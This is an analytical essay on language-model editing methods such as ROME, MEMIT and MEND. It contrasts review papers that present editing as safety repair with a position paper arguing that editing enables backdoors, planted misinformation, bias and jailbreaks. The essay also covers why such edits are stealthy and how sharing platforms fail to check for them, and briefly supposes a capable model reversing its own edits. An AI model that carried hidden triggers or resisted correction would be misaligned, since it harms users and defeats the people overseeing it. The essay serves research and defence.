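# Model editing as safety repair and as attack: how review papers present the two uses

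## What model editing is and why the same method can repair or harm

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing a chosen fact or behaviour in a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model as it was. For example, a GPT model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) showed how to change the weights in a single layer so that the model says "Paris" instead. If the edit works well, the model also answers "Paris" when the question is worded differently, and it still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

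Researchers developed model editing to correct outdated facts and other mistakes without the expense of retraining a large model. The same procedure can insert a truth or a falsehood, and the standard illustration inserts the false claim that the Space Needle is in Paris. Researchers have since used editing to stop models from producing toxic or unsafe text, and others have used it to plant misinformation, bias and hidden triggers. They disagree about which of these uses the field should worry about most. Review papers (also called surveys) matter to that disagreement because they organise and summarise the research, and a newcomer who starts with a review that covers only repair may never learn that the attacks exist.

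### What counts as a successful edit

An edit request is a pair: a prompt xₑ and the answer yₑ that the person editing wants. Write f for the model before the edit and f′ for the model after it. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, a review, divide all possible inputs into two sets. The edit's scope, I, holds the prompt and every rewording of it. The set O holds everything else. The ideal edit then satisfies

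f′(x) = yₑ for every x in I, and f′(x) = f(x) for every x in O.

The edited model should give the new answer to prompts inside the scope and its original answers to all others. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, an earlier review by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), formulates this as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the edit must minimise the error on in-scope prompts without changing any other output. Nobody can fully check that constraint, because out-of-scope prompts include nearly everything a person could type. Researchers test samples instead and report three scores.

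- **Reliability** is the share of edits for which the edited model gives the new answer to the original prompt.
- **Generality** is the share of rewordings that also get the new answer.
- **Locality** is the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same.

*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) notes that other papers use "efficacy" for reliability, "paraphrase" for generality and "specificity" for locality. Researchers also measure these properties in different ways. Some measure locality by how far the model's whole probability distribution shifts on unrelated prompts, which catches changes too small to alter the model's answer.

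A good locality score means little if the unrelated prompts are too easy. In the older question-answering benchmark zsRE, the unrelated question is drawn at random, and Meng and colleagues found that the resulting score is barely sensitive to damage. Unintended changes appear first in similar subjects, so their own dataset, CounterFact, tests those. After an edit to the location of the Eiffel Tower, it might check the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that after an edit to a model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model began naming the same man as vice president.

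Generality has a similar weakness, because checking that an edit survives rewording is a modest test. Wang and colleagues list a harder test, portability, which measures whether the model also gets the consequences of an edit right. For example, a model edited to name a new president should also give the new president's party. Edits often stay narrow. Meng and colleagues say that their edits work in only one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

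### The main families of methods

**Locate-then-edit** methods find the weights tied to a fact and change them directly. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method behind the Space Needle example, edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*), edits thousands together. DINM, a later locate-then-edit method, is for detoxification (making a model stop producing toxic or unsafe text).

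**Learned editors** use a second, smaller network to compute the weight change. The best known is MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues. It starts from the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, which describes how to change each weight to make the new answer more likely. Applied directly, that gradient tends to overfit to the single prompt. For one example and one layer, the gradient is the product of two vectors, one describing the layer's input and the other describing the error at its output. The editor network adjusts both vectors, and their scaled product is the change to the weights. For a square matrix with d rows, the network therefore processes 2d numbers instead of the d² in the full gradient, which makes the method feasible when d is around 10,000. Training penalizes the editor network when the edited model misses the new answer on a rewording and when outputs on unrelated prompts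 change. On a model with 11 billion parameters, MEND's success rate over prompts and rewordings was 89%.

**External memory** methods leave the original model unchanged. According to Wang and colleagues, SERAC stores edits separately from the model, and a classifier checks whether each prompt falls within the scope of a saved edit. If it does, a separate model answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers.

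**In-context editing** is simpler still. It adds the new fact to the model's input, along with worked examples of how to use it. IKE is the standard version.

The first two families change the weights and the last two do not. Some researchers count only changes to the weights as model editing. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), for example, leaves memory methods out of its experiments because they do not modify what the model itself has stored. The distinction also matters for misuse. If an edit is in the weights, anyone who downloads the model gets the edit too. An edit in a store or a prompt works only where someone runs the store or controls the prompt.

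### How ROME rewrites a fact

The first step is to decide which part of the model to edit. Meng and colleagues used a procedure called causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They ran each of 1,000 factual sentences through the model three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the words naming the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its clean value, to see how much of that probability returned. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came through the feed-forward part of the layers, and little came through attention, the part that moves information between words.

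Salehoof and colleagues caution that it is still uncertain how reliable this kind of localisation is. The algebra that follows works on any linear layer, so it does not depend on that reliability.

ROME treats one matrix in the chosen layer as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. A key goes in, representing a subject, and a value comes out, representing what the model has stored about that subject. The symbols are these:

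- W is the existing weight matrix, and W′ the matrix after the edit.
- k is the key for the subject of the edit. To get it, the editor records the layer's activity at the end of the subject's name and averages over several lead-in texts.
- v is the value that should now come out. A short optimisation finds it: v is the vector that, when it replaces the layer's output, makes the model produce the new answer. A second term in this search holds steady what kind of thing the subject is, so that the Space Needle moves to Paris without turning into a restaurant.
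- C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, K Kᵀ, where K is the matrix whose columns are the keys already in the memory. It records which directions the existing keys tend to point in. No one has the full list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text.

The task is to find a W′ that returns v for k exactly, and that otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. Let V hold the stored values. If the original W was already the least-squares fit to the stored pairs, then W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ. Adding the requirement W′k = v brings in one extra term, with an unknown vector r (a Lagrange multiplier): W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + r kᵀ. Subtract the first equation from the second, and nearly everything cancels:

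W′ = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with r = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The numerator of r is the gap between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) restates the update in this form and uses its regularity to look for edited layers.

A toy case makes the side effects visible. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged. The editor wants the key k = (1, 0) to return v = (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k = (1, 0), the denominator is 1, and r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding the update gives

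W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The edited key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as requested. The key (0, 1), at right angles to the edited one, still returns (0, 1), so locality is perfect there. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.4). This unintended change happens because the key overlaps with the edited one. In general, the output for any other key q shifts by r multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. Related subjects tend to have overlapping keys, which is why CounterFact tests neighbours.

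The matrix C helps limit this damage. Suppose the stored keys were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which makes C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The same edit now gives W′ = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]]. The overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.4, 1), much nearer to its old value, but (0, 1), which the edit previously left unchanged, now returns (0.5, 0.5). The update spreads the disturbance to minimize the total squared error over the stored keys, but it can't eliminate that error.

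A single ROME edit did little damage to a real model, GPT-2 XL. On 7,500 CounterFact records, reliability was 100% and generality was 96.4%. The model preferred the correct answer about neighbouring subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. But when Meng and colleagues applied ROME 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, all three scores ended up near 50%. That is about chance level, because each score compares the probabilities of two answers.

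MEMIT addresses this collapse by solving for all the new facts together, spreading the change over several layers, and no longer requiring an exact match. In the first toy case, with C still the identity, its single-layer rule would move the output for k only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), which stores the new fact less fully but disturbs the old ones less. After 10,000 edits on GPT-J, MEMIT's reliability was 98.9% and its generality was 88.6%, while the neighbour score fell from 83.5% to 73.7%.

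### How editing differs from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a trained model, continues the model's training on new examples. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that editing poses serious safety risks, compares the requirements of fine-tuning and editing. The table gives some of its figures. LoRA is a popular form of fine-tuning that saves resources by training small added matrices and freezing the original weights.

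| Method | Examples needed to change one fact | Training needed | Original weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | thousands | yes | 100% |
| LoRA | hundreds | yes | none (adds about 1%) |
| MEND | 1 | yes, for the editor network | up to 4% |
| MEMIT | 1 | no | up to 3.4% |
| ROME | 1 | no | up to 1% |
| IKE | 33 | no | none |

The column of examples probably overstates the gap, because fine-tuning can also work from a single example. When Meng and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL, the model learned the new fact every time, and the fact held for 87.9% of rewordings. However, the score for leaving neighbouring facts intact fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Capping how far any weight could move brought that score back up to 70.3%, but the new fact then held for only 48.7% of rewordings. ROME's advantage over fine-tuning was less its ability to learn from one example than its ability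 to handle rewordings and preserve neighbouring facts at the same time.

How long editing takes depends on how many facts are to change. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds. MEND takes around a tenth of a second, but its editor network must first be trained for hours or days. In a comparison cited by Youssef and colleagues, changing ten facts in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters took under 7 seconds with MEND and almost 170 with MEMIT. For 10,000 facts on GPT-J, the MEMIT paper reports 98 seconds for MEND, about 29 minutes for fine-tuning, 7.4 hours for MEMIT and 12.3 hours for ROME. But the two fastest methods failed in that test, as MEND left the model nearly unchanged and the fine-tuned model could no longer write fluent text. Meng and colleagues add that MEMIT's slowest step, which their code ran one fact at a time, could have run in parallel.

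Recent papers report better results for fine-tuning than earlier ones did. In most earlier comparisons, researchers trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) instead follows the normal practice of cycling through the whole set repeatedly, and finds that all four fine-tuning methods it tests improve, some of them by a lot. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) tests edits written as free text rather than the short facts used in older benchmarks. It finds that carefully configured fine-tuning beats the specialised editors on every measure but one, and suggests that poor settings may explain the earlier failures. The claim that only purpose-built editors can make precise changes is therefore weaker than it looked in 2022. As a result, both maintainers who want to repair a model and attackers who want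 to harm it have more than one tool.

### Why the method does not distinguish repair from harm

In the ROME update, the new answer enters through v, the vector that makes the model produce the answer the editor typed in. No term in the update depends on whether that answer is true or safe, or on who chose it. The same is true of the penalties that train MEND and of the general objective that Wang and colleagues give.

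The definitions make it slightly harder to see that the same method can repair or harm a model. Salehoof and colleagues describe an edit request as a case where the model's current output is incorrect, but their formal condition, f(xₑ) ≠ yₑ, requires only that the output differ from the requested answer. By that condition, "Seattle" is an incorrect answer about the Space Needle if the requested answer is "Paris".

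The benchmarks also don't score edits on whether the new fact is true. Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records has a false fact as its target. False facts make a better test because a model may already give a true statement a fairly high probability, whereas a false one starts out unlikely, so its appearance is good evidence that the edit worked. In one of their tests, on fact-checking, Mitchell and colleagues chose the target label at random, with equal odds for each of the two labels. The MEMIT paper tests both true and false facts. With 10,000 true facts, reliability was 96.7% and generality 89.7%, close to the scores for 10,000 false ones. The two tests score answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that true facts are easier to install than false ones.

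The qualities that make an edit good are useful for both repair and attack. A maintainer correcting a model that gives a dangerous dose for some medicine wants the right dose to appear however a patient phrases the question (generality) and the model's other medical answers to stay the same (locality). Someone planting a wrong dose wants generality so that the error reaches more patients, and locality because a model that starts failing elsewhere attracts attention. Youssef and colleagues argue more generally that a malicious edit with high scores on the usual metrics makes the model do what the attacker intends in chosen situations and behave normally in all others.

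The most extreme case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans, where an attacker's application succeeds whenever it includes the trigger. The formal definition of editing needs almost no change to cover backdoors. The scope I becomes the set of inputs containing the trigger instead of the set of rewordings of a question, and locality on all other inputs keeps the backdoor hidden.

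A method that can both protect and harm is usually called dual use, and the inventors of these tools recognized both uses. Both papers by Meng and colleagues close with a note that the same technique could insert false or damaging information. Mitchell and colleagues used the words "dual use" in a 2021 ethics statement that names backdoors specifically. They thought the maintainers of deployed models, rather than outside intruders, might install backdoors, and they expected the same maintainers to carry out the repairs.

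## The view that editing is mainly a repair technique

A language model's knowledge stops at the date its training data ends, and some of what it learned is wrong or harmful. Retraining could fix these problems but costs too much to repeat for each one, so a method that changes one answer in seconds looks like the natural way to maintain a model. Reviews by Wang and colleagues and by Salehoof and colleagues present editing this way. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes the same case at greater length and adds its own experiments. All three reviews mention misuse, but in no more than a paragraph each.

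### Why a small fix looks better than retraining

Wang and colleagues argue that editing offers a way to "constantly update LLMs with novel knowledge without explicit model re-training". Their first example is GPT-3.5, which can't give a precise account of the footballer Lionel Messi's latest achievements because its knowledge is out of date. Their more serious example is COVID-19. Early guidance about the virus changed as researchers gathered data, and a fact-checking model that had learned only the first version could spread misinformation itself.

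Speed matters as well as cost. Wang and colleagues describe an online question-answering service where users keep reporting wrong answers and developers need to correct each one as it comes in. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to harmful output, listing it with factual errors and outdated knowledge as faults that retraining is too slow and expensive to fix. This is the idea behind a safety patch, a small, quick edit that corrects one unsafe behaviour after a model is released.

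The reviewers also explain why developers should choose editing over more common methods. According to Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning changes the weights without constraint and so risks losing knowledge the model already had. Machine unlearning, which makes a model forget chosen training data, can only remove what the model has learned. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the model's input, but it often brings in irrelevant text too, and Zhang and colleagues add that it gives no fine control over which information changes. Of the six approaches they compare, editing is the only one they credit with precise control, and the only one that can both add to what a model does and remove from it.

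Parts of this comparison haven't held up well. Recent work has narrowed the gap between editing and fine-tuning, and in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, the best overall performer was a form of fine-tuning that trains a single layer. The case against retrieval is also weak. Wang and colleagues reject retrieval because it doesn't change the model's inherent knowledge, but they count SERAC and IKE as editing, and those methods don't change it either. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer a question about recent events, which handles the Messi example without any edit.

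A better argument for changing the weights is that the change is part of the model people download. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, change and share again) can simply leave out a separate filter or store of corrections. Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that users can't get around a change to the weights even if they have them, which is too strong because anyone with the weights can edit them again. Still, undoing a repair takes more skill and effort than leaving out a filter.

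All of this assumes that the person editing knows better than the model. That assumption fails in one of Wang and colleagues' worked examples, which changes the capital of Kazakhstan from Astana to Nur-Sultan. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 but restored the name Astana in September 2022, the year before the review first appeared. The edit would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the usual scores would not have shown the error.

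### From correcting facts to correcting behaviour

The reviewers differ in how far they extend repair beyond correcting facts. Wang and colleagues give three applications (question answering, fact checking and text generation), all of which involve keeping facts current. Under text generation, for example, they describe a system that updates Wikipedia articles when new information about the subject arrives.

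Unsafe behaviour gets much less space. Wang and colleagues give one sentence each to DINM, the detoxification method, and DEPN, which finds the neurons holding private information. Near the end, under the heading "Editable Fairness", they suggest giving a model more nuanced knowledge about a profession so that it treats people in that profession more fairly. They concede that this will be hard because fairness often concerns whole groups rather than specific people.

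Zhang and colleagues treat safety as one of the main reasons to edit models. They divide editing into inserting, modifying and erasing knowledge, and call erasure pivotal for removing bias, harmful knowledge and private data. Their chapter on applications has a section called "Trustworthy AI", which covers toxicity, bias and privacy.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of bias in which a model reads about Anita's law office and then writes that Anita is a nurse. One remedy they describe, DAMA, locates the part of the model's internal representation that carries the stereotype and edits the feed-forward layers to project it out. It reduced gender bias on two benchmarks without hurting performance on unrelated tasks. For privacy, DEPN finds neurons linked to private data and sets their activations to zero, which made the model much less likely to leak that data. Some bias comes from the training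 data as a whole, and Zhang and colleagues think that fixing it will also take better data selection and changes to how developers build models.

They are more critical of the work on toxicity. They say most of these methods stop a model from using harmful words, which also stops it from giving warnings. For example, the model might no longer be able to say "Do not create bombs."

Salehoof and colleagues include safety in their classification of editing research, which sorts work by the type of knowledge that changes: factual, temporal, conceptual, commonsense or social. They define social editing as targeting biased or harmful associations, such as gender stereotypes and toxic completions. One of their examples is BIASEDIT, which trains editor networks like MEND's to make a model assign equal probability to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, so the ideal stereotype score is 50%. A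 second penalty keeps the rest of the model's output stable.

Another of their examples, FAST, addresses a side effect of earlier attempts to remove bias. Forcing a model to treat two groups identically can make it lose accurate knowledge, such as the biological difference between "mom" and "dad". FAST finds the layer most responsible for a particular bias and adds a small trainable module there, leaving the original weights unchanged. Its developers also test whether the model keeps commonsense facts that the correction should not affect.

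Salehoof and colleagues define social editing by its purpose, which is to remove harm. This is odd because factual and temporal knowledge are kinds of content, and an edit to either could be true or false. Defining social editing by its purpose leaves no place in their scheme for an edit that adds a stereotype, although such an edit would change the same associations in the same model.

### How well the repairs worked in one review's tests

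Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods on a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model from 2023. One of their six datasets contains facts added to Wikidata after July 2022, which the model should not know yet. Another, Sanitation, is in contrast about privacy. The model should reply "I don't know" when asked for a particular person's address, for example, without changing its answers to other questions.

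The table gives success and locality, as percentages, for both the recent facts and the private data. Success on the recent facts covers the original prompts and their rewordings. Success on the private data means the model gave the "I don't know" reply. ICE is a simple form of in-context editing that prompts the model to imagine the new fact is true. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA. FT-L and FT-M each fine-tune a single layer, with different training objectives.

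| Method | Recent facts: success | Recent facts: locality | Private data: success | Private data: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 98.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ICE | 60.7 | 33.3 | 72.5 | 56.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 100.0 | 56.4 | 2.5 | 65.5 |
| MEND | 95.8 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| ROME | 97.2 | 54.8 | 85.0 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 97.1 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 67.5 |
| FT-L | 55.8 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 64.3 | 75.0 | 47.1 |

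Six of the eight methods installed more than 95% of the recent facts. On the private data, four of the eight succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. ROME did best, at 85%, but it also changed about half of the answers it should have left alone. MEND produced none of the requested refusals and still changed nearly all the other answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current methods can't handle this task properly.

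These figures are rough. The privacy test has only 80 questions, and the review's text gives slightly different numbers for ROME (90% and 55.6%), apparently from before the team fixed errors in its code. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap between the two tasks.

Another of the datasets is closer to a test of behaviour than of factual knowledge. The editing method must change a chatbot's attitude to a single topic, such as bananas, without affecting what it says about other topics. No method succeeded more than 63% of the time. None of the six datasets tests toxicity or social bias, so Zhang and colleagues' case for those repairs rests on other people's results.

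Even the factual repairs were shallow. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model could use a recent fact, for instance by reasoning from it or recognising another name for its subject, the best method scored 65.4%. Five edits in a row barely changed most scores on general benchmarks, though FT-L's score on one trivia test fell from 45.4 to 34.6. After 1,000 edits, all three methods tested at that length (ROME, AdaLoRA and FT-L) performed much worse on every measure. This is a problem for the view of editing as routine maintenance, because routine maintenance leads to long runs of edits. The review describes newer methods that try to limit the damage, such as AlphaEdit, which confines each change to directions that should not disturb the knowledge the developer wants to keep.

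On this evidence, the argument for editing as repair is strongest for new facts, where editing did best but is least needed because developers could also use retrieval or web search. Editing did worst on private data, where a developer who releases the weights has the most reason to change the model itself.

Some researchers doubt that anyone should edit models. Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad raise the question in a 2023 paper titled "Should We Edit Models?" Zhang and colleagues agree with them that the randomness of language models is a source of creativity as well as complexity, but reply that editing is still worth exploring. This reply does little to answer the doubt, although they add that responsible models will probably need stronger security and accountability as well as editing.

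### Where misuse comes up

Wang and colleagues discuss misuse under "Robust Editing", one of their five directions for future research. They warn that someone could use editing to inject harmful knowledge and easily turn a model into a tool for misinformation, and that the trend towards open release makes safeguards more important. Their only source for the warning is the report on Stanford Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and that report does not study editing attacks. Elsewhere, the review says that editing helps to fight misinformation, and its list of open challenges covers accuracy, theory, scale and unstructured text, but not misuse.

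Their remedy is for editing techniques to identify and counteract unwanted inputs. This could help a company that edits its own model catch bad requests, but it would do little to stop someone who downloads a model and edits it with a tool that has no such check.

Zhang and colleagues give misuse a single sentence in the middle of the paragraph on toxicity, where a reader looking for the risks of editing would probably miss it. They note that one paper, *BadEdit* (2024), uses editing to inject backdoors with a range of attack targets, and then they move on to detoxification. Their reference list still has *BadEdit* as an anonymous conference submission, even though their revised review cites work from as late as October 2024.

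The closing statement on broader impacts by Zhang and colleagues doesn't mention misuse, though a reader would expect a warning there. They write about keeping AI systems accurate and aligned with the desired values, and they include security among the areas that editing could benefit.

Yet their classification has a category for installing falsehoods. Under modification, they separate "knowledge amendment", which corrects errors, from "knowledge disruption", which makes a model give counterfactual answers. They present disruption only as a harder technical test and don't discuss who else might want to do it. They are similarly relaxed about personalised agents, proposing edits that give an agent chosen knowledge, values and rules, perhaps permanently. They expect higher sales to be one of the benefits for shops, but don't discuss whether the shopper or the shop should decide what the agent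 values.

Salehoof and colleagues are the most specific about the danger, but they write only two sentences about it. They name malicious edits that introduce biases, misinformation or backdoors, and they call for ways to verify, audit and certify edited models. They cite no attack research, although their review covers work up to mid-2025 and *BadEdit* had been public for more than a year by then.

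Some recommendations for better repair would also create new ways to attack a model. Wang and colleagues want software to find the facts that need editing, because people are slow and expensive. A simple version would collect new knowledge from websites and social media, question the model about each item, and edit every answer that disagrees. They say that such a system should evaluate what it finds, but the only drawback they name in the simple version is inefficiency. Salehoof and colleagues also want to automate the discovery of edits, using live streams of information, and consider this essential in healthcare and finance. Anyone who could post on the sources that such a system reads would have some influence over what it wrote into the model, without needing access to the weights or any knowledge of editing.

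### Why correcting facts may not make a model safe

A model with corrected facts might still be unsafe, even if every edit worked and nobody abused the method. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, an essay from about 2023, discusses this doubt. Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

The essayist was sceptical from the start but gives two reasons for hope. The first is a suggestion from John Wentworth, who writes about alignment, that with perfect tools for reading a model's internals, developers could find the process it uses to search for ways to reach a goal and redirect it towards a better goal. The second is OpenAI's plan, new at the time, to automate the search for problematic behaviour and internals, for which automatic patching would be a natural next step. But most editing research was about facts such as the location of the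 Eiffel Tower, which the essayist thinks is the wrong target.

The argument turns on a thought experiment. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop telling people where to find poisonous mushrooms. It lists the poisonous species with their habitats and locations, and it replaces each of these facts in the model with a random word of the same type. In a toy world, the essayist accepts, this would work. In the real one it could fail in several ways:

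- The list will probably be incomplete, and a single association that the company missed may be enough to leak the information.
- Users can put the knowledge back, either by pasting in a document about mushrooms or just by mentioning that some are poisonous.
- A model that is trying to harm people doesn't need the facts. It could exaggerate the benefits of foraging, dismiss the risks, and invent a story that governments have already eradicated poisonous mushrooms.
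- A capable model might notice that its knowledge is inconsistent and try to reverse the edits.

The objection about the invented story assumes that the model has a harmful goal, but the company in the example was worried about a chatbot that answers questions it should decline. The objection about pasting in a document assumes only that the model can read, so it is the more serious problem for editing as people actually use it. It also applies to any other method that removes facts from a model and leaves its general abilities alone.

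The mushroom plan has another drawback, which the essayist doesn't raise. A chatbot that knows nothing about death caps can't warn someone who is about to eat one. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about words, noting that a model that can't mention bombs can't tell people not to make them. Whether dangerous knowledge does harm depends on how the model uses it, and deleting the knowledge prevents good uses as well as bad ones.

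For these reasons the essayist wants researchers to work on editing goals and decisions, to let software learn which edits produce a desired result, and to test edited models as agents that act in an environment. One proposed test uses a benchmark that measures how manipulative a model is in text-based games. The essay's objections apply to treating a long list of individual corrections as a way to align a model, not to using editing to correct a wrong medical dose.

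A reader commented below the essay that they had assumed one of the main uses of editing was to help language models meet the censorship requirements of authoritarian governments. Such a government would also consider this repair, since the edit corrects a forbidden answer. Salehoof and colleagues come close to addressing this problem in a short paragraph on ethics, where they call for transparency and community oversight in deciding what to edit.

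### Whether a review of methods should cover misuse

The best defence of these reviews is that they are about methods. A review that explains how editing techniques work, and which work best, is useful to the people who build them. A threat assessment needs different evidence, such as who the attackers are, what access they have, and whether they have easier options. Attackers can also use fine-tuning, so reviewers of editing may feel no special duty to discuss attacks. Salehoof and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a broad classification over detailed analysis and left out a detailed comparison with neighbouring fields.

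Timing is also part of the defence. Wang and colleagues first published their review in 2023, and *BadEdit* was still under review when Zhang and colleagues cited it, so the two groups could hardly have summarised a large body of attack research then.

However, the reviewers go beyond describing methods and recommend editing as a way to make models fairer, less toxic and better at protecting privacy. This makes the effect of editing on safety part of their subject, including the harm that the same methods can do. The reviewers already discuss other drawbacks at length, such as damage to unrelated knowledge and failure after many edits, so they can't say that drawbacks are outside the scope of a methods review. Zhang and colleagues also released EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit that makes it easier for anyone to edit a language model for any purpose.

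This objection applies most strongly to Zhang and colleagues, who devote a whole section to trustworthy AI and one sentence to backdoors. It applies less to Wang and colleagues, whose applications are all factual and whose warning is clear, though badly sourced. Salehoof and colleagues name the right dangers, but they can't appeal to timing as the earlier reviewers can, and they make the removal of bias and toxicity one of their five main categories.

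Salehoof and colleagues could have met the objection without a full threat assessment. They already describe how well social edits work in terms of reliability, generality and locality, and could have described published attacks in the same terms, with references, in about a page.

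## The view that editing is a serious security risk

Youssef and colleagues devote a whole paper to misuse, which the reviews of methods cover in a paragraph at most. In this position paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, they argue that editing has properties attackers want, that researchers have already shown harmful uses, that model-sharing platforms don't verify how models have been changed, and that the public and institutions are barely aware of the problem. The paper reports no new experiments, so its case depends on the studies it cites.

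### Why editing might appeal to an attacker

Good code for most editing methods is free online. Libraries such as EasyEdit and FastEdit offer a simple interface and examples, so Youssef and colleagues think someone with little programming skill could edit a model for a harmful purpose.

Editing also takes little time and data. MEND and MEMIT can change ten facts in seconds or minutes, not counting the time needed to train MEND's editor network. For backdoors, the paper cites *BadEdit*, which needed as few as 15 poisoned examples and 120 seconds, but the paper doesn't name the model used to get those figures.

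The paper cites ROME's scores on GPT-2 XL with the zsRE dataset, 99.8% for reliability and 88.1% for generality, as evidence that editing works well. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that scores like these depend on generous marking. The usual test feeds the model each correct word of the answer as it goes along, so one mistake can't lead to another, and cuts the output off at the length of the right answer. Yang and colleagues let the model write freely and had a second language model judge the result. Under this test, six editing methods corrected Llama-2-7b-chat's answers to an average of only 38.5% of the questions it had previously got wrong, although earlier papers reported success rates of about 96%.

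An attacker might do better than that, because on CounterFact, where every target is false, ROME still succeeded 83.6% of the time on the same model under the stricter marking. But the planted answer appeared for only 42.0% of the varied prompts, so many users would not see it.

Youssef and colleagues use "stealthy" to mean that an edit leaves unrelated knowledge and general abilities unchanged. Yang and colleagues' tests support this for single edits, which had only minor side effects. The position paper adds that ROME's change is hard to notice because it affects just one matrix and doesn't slow the model down. That is true for someone who has only the edited model, but anyone who also has the original can compare the two files and find the matrix that differs.

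The five papers on harmful uses cover backdoors, bias, misinformation and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). In one, editing a single gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 also increased most other kinds of bias. In another, false facts spread from edited models to unedited ones through conversation. All five are laboratory studies, which show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would fool anyone.

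Some of these experiments used IKE, which doesn't change the model's weights. An attacker using IKE has to control the prompt, so these experiments aren't direct evidence about the danger of downloading an edited model. Youssef and colleagues suggest that an attacker could control the prompt by tampering with a user's messages on their way to a remote model.

### What the sharing platforms check

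Most open-weight models reach their users through Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload a model, download other people's and share altered versions. Youssef and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a model for summarising news and says it was fine-tuned on a large news dataset. The model summarises well, but it also contains edits that push a political view. To catch this, someone would have to verify that the publisher made the model using only the training described, and no platform does this.

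According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader writes a model's description and states its base model. The site has categories for four kinds of derived model: fine-tunes, adapters (small add-ons such as LoRA), merges of several models, and quantized models, which store the weights at lower precision. It has no category for edited models.

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that the site scans every file each time someone changes a repository, and VirusTotal (2025) announced that its own scan results would appear there too. These scanners look for dangerous code, so they would not detect a false claim about vaccines edited into a model's weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that no scanner could find a hidden behaviour in the weights, because it looks like any other ability until the trigger appears. This is probably too pessimistic, since Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored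 language models at scale* (2026) describes three observable signs of a backdoored model, but these signs can protect users only if platforms check for them.

### Awareness, and what the EU's AI Act requires

Youssef and colleagues cite studies in which people found text from language models credible. They infer that a user who noticed a planted falsehood would attribute it to the model's ordinary unreliability and not suspect an attack. This seems likely, but the studies are about trust in AI text generally, and none tested how people react to an edited model.

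The paper objects that most rules cover the training process and its data, while companies such as Anthropic and bodies such as the UK's AI Safety Institute study the risks a model has from the start. Developers of open-weight models do consider what others might do to those models. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) studies deliberate tampering with the company's own open-weight model, but it focuses on malicious fine-tuning and does not mention editing in its threat model.

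Youssef and colleagues name the EU's AI Act as a partial exception, citing Article 15(5) as acknowledging the risk of targeted malicious changes to language models and requiring preventive measures. But the text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers only high-risk AI systems and doesn't mention language models or editing. These systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, developers must also guard against attacks on pre-trained components used in training, which the Act calls model poisoning.

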